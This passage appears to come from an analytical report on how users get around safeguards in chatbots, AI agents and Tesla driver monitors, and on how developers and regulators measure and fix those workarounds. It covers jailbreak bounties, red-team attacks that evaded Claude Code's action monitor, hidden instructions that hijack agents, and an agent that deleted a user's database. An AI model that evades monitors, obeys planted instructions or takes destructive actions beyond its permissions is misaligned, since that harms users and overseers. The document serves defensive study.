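The developer then has to reproduce the workaround, because some claims are wrong. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. A company has an interest in rejecting such claims, so an outside tester's verdict would be more convincing.

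Some workarounds succeed only occasionally. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold keeps the company from investigating flukes, but it could exclude serious attacks. If an attack works 10% of the time and 1,000 agents read the page that contains it, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them.

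To decide which workaround to fix first, a developer needs to estimate the expected harm of each, which is the share of all sessions that use it multiplied by the average harm in those sessions. The most popular workaround on a forum may not be the most urgent. A workaround that affects 1% of sessions and does one unit of harm in each has an expected harm of 0.01 per session. One that affects only one session in 100,000 but does 10,000 units of harm in each has an expected harm of 0.1, ten times as much.

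In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A public jailbreak gets the full score for being easy to find. None of the four scores measures how many people use the jailbreak, so the developer has to estimate that separately.

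The rating also depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today it would rate CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

Developers may reasonably leave minor workarounds alone. OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information easily found with a search engine. For more serious jailbreaks, Anthropic estimated in a 2025 report that it can often adjust its filters within one to ten days, but that a flaw requiring a new kind of defence could take weeks or months to fix.

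Anthropic tested the faster kind of fix on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its safeguards. It trained a filter on AI-written variations of the earlier half, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though releasing it could take days. False alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, and those extra refusals could lead more users to look for jailbreaks.

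### Checking whether the fix worked

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the automated check on Claude Code's actions. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen, to test whether the fix worked beyond the reported examples. Anthropic reports that the improved check caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

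A good test result doesn't show that fewer people use the workaround. In December 2023, Tesla recalled cars to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot. NHTSA (2024) counted 20 crashes in cars that had received the software update. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. It asked Tesla for weekly counts of steering-wheel warnings in cars with and without the update, the strikes and suspensions for each car, and the miles driven with and without Autopilot.

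A count of Autopilot's warnings to drivers is hard to interpret by itself. Warnings may fall because drivers are more attentive, because they use Autopilot less, or because more of them have bought weights to defeat the monitor. They may rise because the monitor has become stricter. Mileage figures account for changes in how much people drive, but Tesla would need other evidence, such as sales of weights or video from volunteers' cars, to tell attentive drivers from those using weights.

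Developers can track several measures over time.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Days from the first public post to the release of a fix | People may have used the workaround privately long before the post |
| Availability | Share of days on which a serious public workaround works | Small changes to the workaround may defeat the fix |
| Share of sessions affected | Sessions that use the workaround, divided by all sessions | A detector's flags include false alarms |
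| Switching | Share of affected users who adopt another workaround after the fix | Users may switch to another product, where the developer can't see them |

In a 2025 report, Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often, for models with its strongest protection against helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. If a new one appears every m days and takes d days to fix, and they don't overlap, the share of days on which one is available is d/m. With a five-day fix, Anthropic would meet a target of one day in ten only if such jailbreaks appeared no more than once every 50 days.

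### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a developer runs a detector on 1,000,000 sessions, and users use a workaround in 0.1% of them, or 1,000. The detector catches 95% of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions (its false-positive rate). It flags 950 of the 1,000 real cases and 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary sessions, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. If 10% of sessions involved the workaround, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

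A developer that automatically suspended the user after every flag would suspend users over more than ten ordinary sessions for each real case. That many false positives might be acceptable if the penalty were a reminder, or if each real case could help someone build a weapon. It would be hard to justify suspending that many accounts by mistake to stop a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear.

Requiring three flags before a penalty gives honest users limited protection. If false alarms are independent, an honest user has about an 8% chance of getting at least three in 100 sessions. If the three flags must come within ten sessions, the chance for any given ten falls to about one in 9,000. But false alarms are often not independent. A driver whose glasses confuse the camera may get one on every sunny trip and could quickly lose access.

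A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, 855 real cases and about 100 false ones remain, so about 90% of those flags are right. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both tend to mistake security researchers' work for attacks, the second will remove few of those false alarms.

Appeals provide some evidence of mistaken bans, but they don't give an error rate. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Many users who didn't appeal may have known they had broken the rules, while some who had done nothing wrong may have given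 up or opened another account.

A detector with many false alarms can still help a developer estimate how common a workaround is. Let F be the share of sessions that it flags, s its sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The true share of sessions with the workaround is then (F − f)/(s − f). In the example, this is (1.094% − 1%)/(95% − 1%), or 0.1%. But when the workaround is rare, a small error in f can make the estimate far too high or too low. If f is actually 1.05% and the developer assumes 1%, the estimate will be 0.1% when the true share is under 0.05%.

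Sensitivity is also hard to measure on ordinary traffic. The detector in the example misses 50 real cases among 989,060 unflagged sessions, so a reviewer would have to read almost 20,000 of those sessions to find one. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a more practical approach, in which the company runs its detectors on systems that people try to jailbreak for a bounty. The company knows who succeeded, so it can check how many of them the detectors caught. The result may not apply to ordinary users, whose methods are probably different.

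### Bounty programmes

In 2025 Anthropic was offering $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help with weapons of mass destruction. It calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled tester $520 an hour for 50 hours' work, the average time taken by the four people who answered all eight questions in an earlier public challenge. In that challenge, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first question.

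In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks to $50,000. Testers must apply to join the private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may put off many jailbreakers.

Developers can use a bounty to test how hard a safeguard is to defeat, but not to measure how many people are defeating it. According to SC Media, testers in a public bounty spent an estimated 1,000 hours on about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Fable 5. They found two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal ones. The rule of three would put the success rate for universal jailbreaks below about 3 in 100,000 attempts, but it assumes that attempts are independent, and testers often try variations of one idea.

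People who collect bounties are not always helping the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have received bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. Those bounties were for ordinary software flaws, but someone could also report one jailbreak and keep a better one to use or sell. Anthropic's 2025 report therefore includes a plan to compare its rewards with black-market prices.

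### Threat reports

AI companies also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators find suspicious activity through their own tools, partners and public sources, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve safeguards. The September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm from December 2025 to August 2026, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse.

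These reports show what determined attackers can do, but they are poor evidence of how common workarounds are. Anthropic warns in the September report that its cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it chose accounts with enough detail to study. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun is unlikely to appear in either.

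A company also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for other video models. The 2026 edition notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. If a jailbreaker moves to a competitor's chatbot, the first company records less misuse even though total misuse hasn't changed.

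### Clio and similar usage analysis

Companies can look for patterns in ordinary use without staff reading everyone's conversations. Anthropic does this with Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how an AI model first summarises each conversation without personal details, for example by stating what the user asked for. Clio then groups similar conversations and discards groups with too few conversations or users. Finally, another model checks the description of each remaining group for private information and scores it from 1 to 5.

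Anthropic used privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A sample of this size can show how people commonly use an agent, but could still miss rare workarounds. If 0.1% of the sessions used a workaround, that would be 400 sessions. Split evenly among ten workarounds, they would form groups of 40, and a tool that discarded groups of fewer than 50 would remove them all. Discarding small groups protects people with unusual conversations, but it can also hide a workaround when it is new and easiest to contain.

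The privacy protection is not perfect either. Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could get through if several stages fail together, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic audits the tool regularly to reduce these risks, but *CLIOPATRA* argues that private information can still leak.

### What monitoring misses

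Developers can't see all of their users. Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer without sending its developer any data, and open-source agents such as OpenClaw have no central record of what their users approve. When an OpenClaw owner connects the agent to a commercial model, the model's developer receives the requests but may not know which ones belong to the same session. According to Darwin AI's summary of Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Anthropic can see individual actions by agents that other people build on its models but can't always combine them into sessions.

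Cars send data to their manufacturer, but the data has gaps. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators point out that Tesla may receive nothing after a crash that destroys the car's communication system. The company also counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash, whereas NHTSA uses 30. The senators add that NHTSA doesn't require manufacturers to report how many miles their cars drive, so the public can't calculate crash rates from the agency's counts.

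Privacy rules limit what a company can examine, and the people who share their data may not be typical users. When Anthropic reviewed suspicious Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, it included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. People who deliberately avoid safeguards may be less likely to agree, in which case the review would understate how common workarounds are.

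Users also become more secretive when they know someone is watching, as the Discord jailbreakers and South Korean Tesla owners did. A fall in public posts after a fix or a ban may therefore mean either that people have stopped using a workaround or that they have moved the discussion elsewhere. Developers could join private groups under false names, but this would seriously intrude on mostly harmless conversations, and members who found out would have good reason to trust the company less.

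A developer can compare two sources to estimate roughly how many workarounds it has missed. Suppose it finds 40 in public posts and 50 in its own records, with 20 appearing in both. Its records then contain half of the public ones. If the sources are independent, the records contain about half of all workarounds, so the total is about 100. The developer has found 70 of them and missed about 30. The true total is probably higher, because a popular workaround is more likely to appear in both sources and a private one may appear in neither.

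The most active communities can make a jailbreak seem more common than it is. Counting posts exaggerates how many people write jailbreaks, because a few regulars each post many of them. Counting the accounts that post them avoids this but misses readers who copy a prompt without posting. To estimate use among ordinary customers, a developer could draw a random sample of accounts, ask their owners for permission to review some sessions, and report how many refused.

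## Changing the product so that workarounds are harder and less wanted

A developer that discovers a workaround can make the safeguard stricter, but this also annoys people who were using the product properly, and some of them will then want the workaround too. In 2018, a tall Tesla owner with injured wrists strapped a weight to his steering wheel after an update made the reminders to hold the wheel more frequent. If the developer relaxes the safeguard instead, fewer people need a workaround, but only because the product now allows what the workaround was for.

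Which choice is worse depends on how many people defeat the stricter version. Suppose drivers look away from the road for a share R of the time under a relaxed monitor and a smaller share S under a strict one. Drivers who defeat the strict monitor look away for a larger share D. If a share w of drivers defeat it, the average driver looks away for wD + (1 − w)S of the time, so the strict monitor is better if w is below (R − S)/(D − S). If R is 10%, S is 4% and D is 60%, the strict monitor is better if fewer than about 11% of drivers defeat it. A more accurate monitor avoids part of this trade-off, because removing false reminders leads fewer drivers to defeat it without making the others look away more.

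Nobody appears to have measured these shares on real roads, and the evidence on both sides is anecdotal. The 2018 thread and the press report linking plastic heads to a stricter software update suggest that strictness creates demand for workarounds. Tesla became less strict in 2025, when owners heard they would get fewer "nags" and Musk promoted software that made it easier to text at the wheel. Many of the videos of sleeping drivers that NBC News found are from 2026, but better software or more people filming could also explain this. A proper test would compare the same drivers' attention before and after a change in strictness.

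Drivers who dislike a strict monitor can also turn the assistance off. IIHS, the insurers' research group, describes partial automation as a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer. If that is right, drivers who turn it off lose some comfort but are no less safe. Developers of chatbots and agents have more reason to worry, since a frustrated user may switch to a product with weaker safeguards.

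### What a driver monitor can detect

Carmakers have several ways to check for an attentive driver, and each misses something different.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turning force on the wheel | A hand that pulls slightly to one side | A light or evenly balanced grip, and where the driver is looking |
| Touch on the wheel | Contact with the rim, even without force | Where the driver is looking |
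| Cabin camera | The direction of the driver's head or eyes | A driver who faces the road but is thinking about something else |
| Seat and belt sensors | Someone who seems to be seated and belted | Whether that person is awake |

A touch sensor would have spared owners the reminders they got while both hands were on the wheel. It would not have caught a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone, which is the main argument for a camera. But glasses and low sun can cause false alarms with a camera, and the plastic heads are designed to fool it.

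Using two checks makes a workaround harder, because the driver has to fool both, but it can also make reminders more frequent. If the wheel sensor and the camera each give two false reminders an hour, a car that acts on both separately gives four. The carmaker can avoid some of these by using the result of one check to adjust the other. For example, the car could wait longer before reminding drivers to put their hands on the wheel if the camera shows that they are watching the road.

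Escalating warnings make the remaining false alarms less disruptive. A driver who looks away for a few seconds gets a light on the dashboard, then a sound, and loses use of the system only after ignoring both. But drivers learn the timing, as they did in the month-long study by Mueller and colleagues, so they can learn from a predictable sequence how little they have to do.

A lockout at the end of the warning sequence gives drivers a reason to respond, but it also makes a defeat device, such as a plastic head, more valuable. A driver who could lose FSD for a week has more to gain from such a device than one who could lose it for half an hour.

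### The 2023 Autopilot recall

The largest attempt to fix a driver monitor in cars already on the road followed crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. According to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), the US regulator, NHTSA, spent years investigating these crashes. It began meeting with Tesla about the results on October 16, 2023, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On December 12, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars. Tesla conceded in its defect report, which NHTSA later quoted, that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but made clear that it disagreed with the regulator's findings.

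The remedy was a software update. According to a description quoted by Teslarati, the changes varied "depending on vehicle hardware". They included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to turn the automatic steering on and off, and extra checks when drivers used it away from motorways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising would temporarily lose the automatic steering.

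Larger alerts can help an honest driver who hadn't noticed the old ones, but not a driver with a weight on the wheel if the car never shows an alert. The threat of suspension has the same limit, because it adds a harsher penalty for getting caught without making the wheel sensor any better at detecting misuse.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that when the regulator tested updated cars with their cameras covered, it was "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began compared with cars that lacked the update. Covering the camera therefore seemed to bring back the old warning times. This test is more informative than the 20 crashes in updated cars mentioned earlier. Those crashes don't show that the update failed, since even a remedy that halved the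 crash rate would leave some crashes among two million cars.

The review also raised the problem that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it later, according to Auto Dealer Today. Drivers who choose stricter supervision probably need it less than those who decline it. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall did not include other updates Tesla had released that "appear related" to the agency's concerns.

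NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had the update by the end of 2025, so poor take-up was not the problem. Such wide take-up is the great advantage of fixing a safeguard in software, but it doesn't show that drivers are more attentive. NHTSA does not seem to have published a conclusion to its review. The August 2026 recall in China went further in one respect, by adding camera monitoring to cars that had relied on the steering wheel to monitor drivers.

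### The IIHS ratings

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published the first ratings of safeguards on partial automation. Its test protocol is based on the principle that drivers should keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. To get the top rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hands, give visible and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It must also be unusable when automatic emergency braking is switched off.

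IIHS rated none of the 14 systems good. It rated one acceptable (Teammate, on the Lexus LS), two marginal and 11 poor. Four of the categories it scored bear most directly on workarounds.

| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cooperative steering | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

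Cooperative steering means that the car doesn't discourage the driver from steering along with it. Both Tesla systems and General Motors' Super Cruise rated poor in this category. The rating is relevant to workarounds because the best argument owners gave for weights was that answering a reminder can switch the automatic steering off by accident. The other 11 of the 14 systems show that a car can accept the driver's steering without discouraging it. A carmaker that copied them could remove one motive for using a weight without relaxing any check.

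IIHS president David Harkey was encouraged that at least one system had done well in each category, which he took to mean that the fixes were "readily available". That is somewhat generous for driver monitoring, where the highest rating was "acceptable". Two Ford systems earned that rating but were still rated "poor" overall, partly because of how they handled switched-off safety features.

The ratings compare designs and don't measure what drivers do, so many owners could still defeat a system with good marks. The ratings are also old. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* notes that the two Tesla systems ran software from before the December 2023 recall. The institute expected "rapid" improvements, but its headlines from May to October 2026 include no new safeguard ratings, so a buyer who looks up a 2026 car may find marks for software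 that is three years old.

### China's mandatory standard

China is setting minimum requirements by law. About 70% of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 have Level 2 assistance (唐, *组合驾驶辅助系统安全国家标准发布*, 2026). On June 27, 2026, the authorities approved GB 47955-2026, the country's first mandatory safety standard for such systems, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (新京报, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布*, 2026). Tesla's Shanghai company, BYD, Xiaomi and an affiliate of Huawei were among the many firms that helped draft it.

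The warning times come from a September 2025 consultation draft by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (Intelligent and connected vehicles: safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems), and apply above 10 km/h. The table shows running totals of the longest delay the draft allows at each stage, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away from the road. Carmakers may warn sooner or skip stages.

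| What the driver does | First reminder | Stronger reminder | Warning to take control at once | Car starts to bring itself to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both hands off the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | Not required | 25 s |
| Takes both hands off, with eyes confirmed on the road | 10 s | 20 s | Not required | 30 s |
| Looks away from the road | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 23 s |

Only the most advanced of the three classes of system, which can follow a navigation route, has to stop the car in this way. The two basic classes must keep the final warning going for at least 10 seconds.

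*脱手五秒就报警*, by the motoring columnist 车德钢 (2026), gives the same five-second limits for the final standard and the same intervals of three, five and ten seconds after a driver looks away. *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (太原新闻网, 2026), a reprint of a People's Daily article, confirms that the final version has all three kinds of warning and requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the task.

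At 100 km/h a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds and 640 metres in 23. The rules therefore catch only long lapses. If a driver looks away, the draft requires the car to keep reminding them until their gaze has been back on the road for at least 200 milliseconds. The car need not remind a driver who reads a phone for four seconds, glances up and reads for another four. Chinese drivers will probably learn this timing too.

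The longer allowance for drivers whose eyes are on the road sensibly spares attentive people some false reminders. But a plastic head that fooled the camera would let its owner drive with no hands on the wheel for ten seconds instead of five. The driver can't switch off the hands check while the system is active, so without a weight on the wheel as well, the head would give the owner only five extra seconds at a time.

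#### Lockouts and covered cameras

The assistance is locked for at least 30 minutes if the car has had to stop itself, or if the driver gets three of the stronger reminders within 30 minutes. The driver can't cancel the lockout by hand during that period of driving. These numbers come from 车德钢's column, not the ministry. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) supports the general rule. It describes an April 2026 draft that requires the assistance to stay off for a specified time after either event. It is unclear whether restarting the car would end the lockout sooner.

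This rule should rarely affect an ordinary driver. Drivers studied by Mueller and colleagues set off 4.2 escalated warnings per 1,000 miles in their first week. At that warning rate, if warnings came independently, someone who drove 30 miles in half an hour would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting three. This estimate is rough because the Chinese thresholds differ from Tesla's. Warnings also cluster, so the people who lose their assistance under the Chinese rule will mostly be those who keep ignoring reminders, along with some whose face or grip the sensors keep misreading.

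Drivers who cover the camera lose automatic lane changes, according to the column. The official draft has a more general version of this rule, under which the system must not take the car out of its lane if the car can't check the driver's gaze. The draft also requires driver monitoring to be working before the system can start. If monitoring fails later, the system must switch off in good time, apart from exceptions the carmaker has declared. A driver who covers the lens before setting off should therefore get no assistance, while one who covers it on the way may keep lane-keeping for a while. This is stricter than what NHTSA found in updated Teslas.

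A plastic head avoids the rule because the camera is uncovered and appears to be working. The draft even lets carmakers use head position when they can't track the driver's eyes, and head position is easier to imitate than a moving gaze. But it also requires them to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a carmaker would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee plastic heads when they are openly on sale.

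车德钢 cites industry estimates that stricter monitoring, using infrared cameras, driver monitoring and tamper-proof data recorders, costs at least several hundred yuan per car, and suggests that some makers may drop driver assistance from their cheapest models because of the cost.

### Filters and fixes for chatbots

A chatbot's developer can make jailbreaks harder by adding classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise dangerous content. One checks the user's request and another checks the reply as the chatbot writes it, and either can stop the exchange. A disguised request may get the chatbot to answer, but the answer usually has to contain the dangerous information in a form the user can understand, so the second classifier can catch it.

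Anthropic reported in early 2025 that such filters cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The version it tested made the model about 24% more expensive to run and refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests. That is 3,800 extra refusals in every million requests, and each one gives somebody with a harmless question a reason to look for a jailbreak.

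Rapid fixes have a similar drawback, which can build up. The quick retraining described earlier raised false alarms on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. If every fix added as much, five would raise the rate to about 36%. A developer that only responds to new jailbreaks will therefore end up with a filter that blocks many students and researchers. The developer also needs to loosen the filter periodically by retraining it on harmless requests it wrongly blocked.

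Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 to reduce needless refusals. Fewer needless refusals should reduce demand for jailbreaks, though the company measured only the refusals. They should also make real attacks easier to find. Suppose 1,000 people a day rephrase a blocked question and 20 of them mean harm. If the developer prevents 85% of the other 980 cases, 147 remain, and the share of people who mean harm rises from 2% to 12%. An investigator would then have to read about eight conversations, instead of 50, to find one of them.

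Passing blocked questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, also makes a safeguard less annoying. Someone whose question about a blood test is blocked still gets an answer, which may be good enough, so they have less reason to look for a workaround than someone who gets a flat refusal. This works only if the weaker model's answer to the same question can't cause serious harm. Users also need to notice the switch, or they may expect the stronger model's accuracy and trust the reply too much.

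None of this helps with downloaded models, because the filters are separate from the model and anyone who runs a private copy can leave them out.

### Isolation and approval for agents

The most promising change for agents is to start each one in isolation and let the owner add access as needed. The agent can read and change files in one project folder and reach a short list of websites, and it needs approval only to go beyond these limits. Because the operating system enforces the limits, an agent that misunderstands an instruction, or obeys a hidden one, still can't open files outside the folder, such as family photos.

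Anthropic reported in October 2025 that isolating Claude Code in this way reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use. This should help people read the prompts that remain, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

However, reading prompts more carefully adds little to the protection that isolation gives. Suppose again that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and that isolation contains 80% of the damage. If the user catches 5% of harmful actions, as the testers did late in a session, the earlier formula gives the equivalent of 1.9 harmful actions getting past both safeguards. If the user catches 17%, as the testers did early on, the figure is 1.7. Improving isolation from 80% to 90% would halve either figure. Fewer prompts probably help more by giving owners less reason to switch off every safeguard at once.

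#### When to ask

Developers still have to choose which actions need approval. A prompt is worth showing if pqH is greater than c, where p is the chance that an action is harmful, q the chance that the user catches it, H the harm it would do, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, the user catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and each interruption costs five cents. For an edit to a backed-up file, where a mistake costs $5, the prompt saves less than a tenth of a cent on average. For deleting the only copy of something worth $5,000, it saves 68 cents. An agent that asks about both wastes the user's attention on the edit and makes the user more likely to miss a harmful deletion.

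About 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, so an agent that asked only before those would interrupt its owner about once in 125 actions. Developers could make interruptions even rarer by making more actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a bin, saving a copy of a database before changing it, or holding an email for a minute before sending it. Replit's agent would have caused far less alarm if it could have deleted only a copy of Jason Lemkin's database.

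A rule based on single actions can miss harmful combinations such as Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Reading a private file and opening a web page are each harmless enough alone, but an agent that has done both should ask before sending anything out, because nobody can undo a leak.

Another option is to let a second model judge each action and stop only the ones that look risky. Anthropic has made this the default in Claude Code, in place of most approval prompts. The second model doesn't tire after 50 decisions, which is an advantage when users approve almost every prompt. But it also makes mistakes, as Apollo Research's attacks showed, and relying on it gives the owner less practice in supervising the agent. Anthropic could test whether the redesign made workarounds less wanted by comparing how many sessions start with all checks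 off before and after the change.

#### Naming the risky settings

Developers can at least make sure people know what they are switching off. Anthropic, for example, put the word "dangerously" into the name of the option that turns off Claude Code's permission prompts. Many people evidently use such options anyway, and they soon stop heeding a warning they type every morning without incident. A plain name is still fairer than a euphemism such as "fast mode", particularly to a beginner who copies the setting from a tutorial.

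Permissions that expire might help more. If a "don't ask again" rule lapsed after a week or at the end of a project, a permission the owner granted while tired would not last indefinitely. The owner would have to decide again, perhaps about a newer version of the agent that deserves more trust than the old one did. Too many renewal requests would also annoy people, so it would make sense to keep harmless rules and expire only those that allow deletion, payments or running arbitrary programs.

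The security fixes and skill scanning described earlier protect OpenClaw's owners from attackers even if the owners do nothing. They protect owners less when the owners themselves give the agent too much access, and version 2.0 leaves its new sandbox off by default.

OpenClaw's developers could keep the short setup but turn the sandbox on by default and offer a few ready-made sets of permissions for common jobs, such as sorting a calendar or building a website. Beginners who follow the quickest route would then start in the sandbox, and a video that skips the security settings would do less harm.

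## Changing what users are told and what they answer for

A better camera does not change a driver's belief that his car can drive safely without supervision, or that other owners sleep on the motorway unharmed. Companies and governments have tried to change such beliefs through product names, advertising rules and penalties, but they have seldom checked whether users then behave differently.

### What a name leads people to expect

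In the AAA Foundation's experiment with the invented names "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist", each group also heard a different description of the system, so the name alone may not explain why the "AutonoDrive" group expected too much. IIHS came closer to isolating the effect of the name in a survey of more than 2,000 drivers, published in 2019. The survey gave drivers the names of Level 2 systems then on sale, without the carmaker or any description, and asked what would be safe to do while using them. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel. For every other name, the share was 33% or less. About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with about 3% for the others.

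Many respondents had probably read about Autopilot or seen clips of it, so the survey measured reactions to the name's reputation as well as to the word itself. It also recorded people's opinions rather than how they drove. A name can also lead people to underestimate a system. General Motors designed Super Cruise, which was also in the survey, for hands-free driving, but at least two-thirds of the people asked about it did not think that would be safe.

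#### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles filed accusations against Tesla over its advertising, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found that calling the system "Autopilot" broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the name follows a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

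The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The California DMV accepted the findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla failed to address its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise.

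InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* links the case to Tesla's decision to drop Autosteer, its automatic steering, from new cars, which in effect ended the Autopilot name. Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which is odd because "full self-driving" suggests that nobody has to drive, whereas an aircraft's autopilot still needs a pilot. The DMV established that Tesla had complied, but it does not seem to have asked buyers before and after the change whether they thought they could look away from the road. That would have been an inexpensive way to find out whether the case had worked.

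#### China's advertising limits

In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance crashed and killed three students. The crash raised concerns about advertisements that presented cars as self-driving, according to eNCA's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. The next month, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using such language, and Xiaomi changed "smart driving" to "assisted driving" on its order page. An AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) dates a ban on ambiguous terms such as "advanced smart driving" to August 2025.

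The old vocabulary survived the renaming. In November 2026 the lawyer Tian Yongwei told a panel that some dealers presented Level 2 systems as "autonomous driving" or a way to "free your hands", according to 法治周末's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026). Drivers, and even the news reports that warn them, still use 智驾 (*zhijia*), short for "smart driving". This does not prove that the renaming failed, because people can use the word and still know the system's limits. But a rule that binds carmakers has little effect on what owners call the feature in their own groups, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of drivers' beliefs before and after the renaming.

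### Warnings that can spread the habit

A warning can give people the wrong idea about what is normal. In an experiment by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues at Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, visitors who passed a sign stating that many past visitors had removed petrified wood took 7.92% of the marked pieces the researchers had left beside the path. Visitors took 1.67% when the sign simply asked them not to remove the wood. Both signs were meant to prevent theft, but only the first included a descriptive norm (many people take the wood) along with the injunctive norm (people shouldn't take it).

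Averages can have a similar effect. In 2007 Wesley Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. The increase disappeared when the researchers added a smiley face to light users' messages to show approval. By analogy, if a carmaker told drivers that the average owner gets eight attention reminders per 100 miles, a driver who usually gets two might conclude that he was being too careful.

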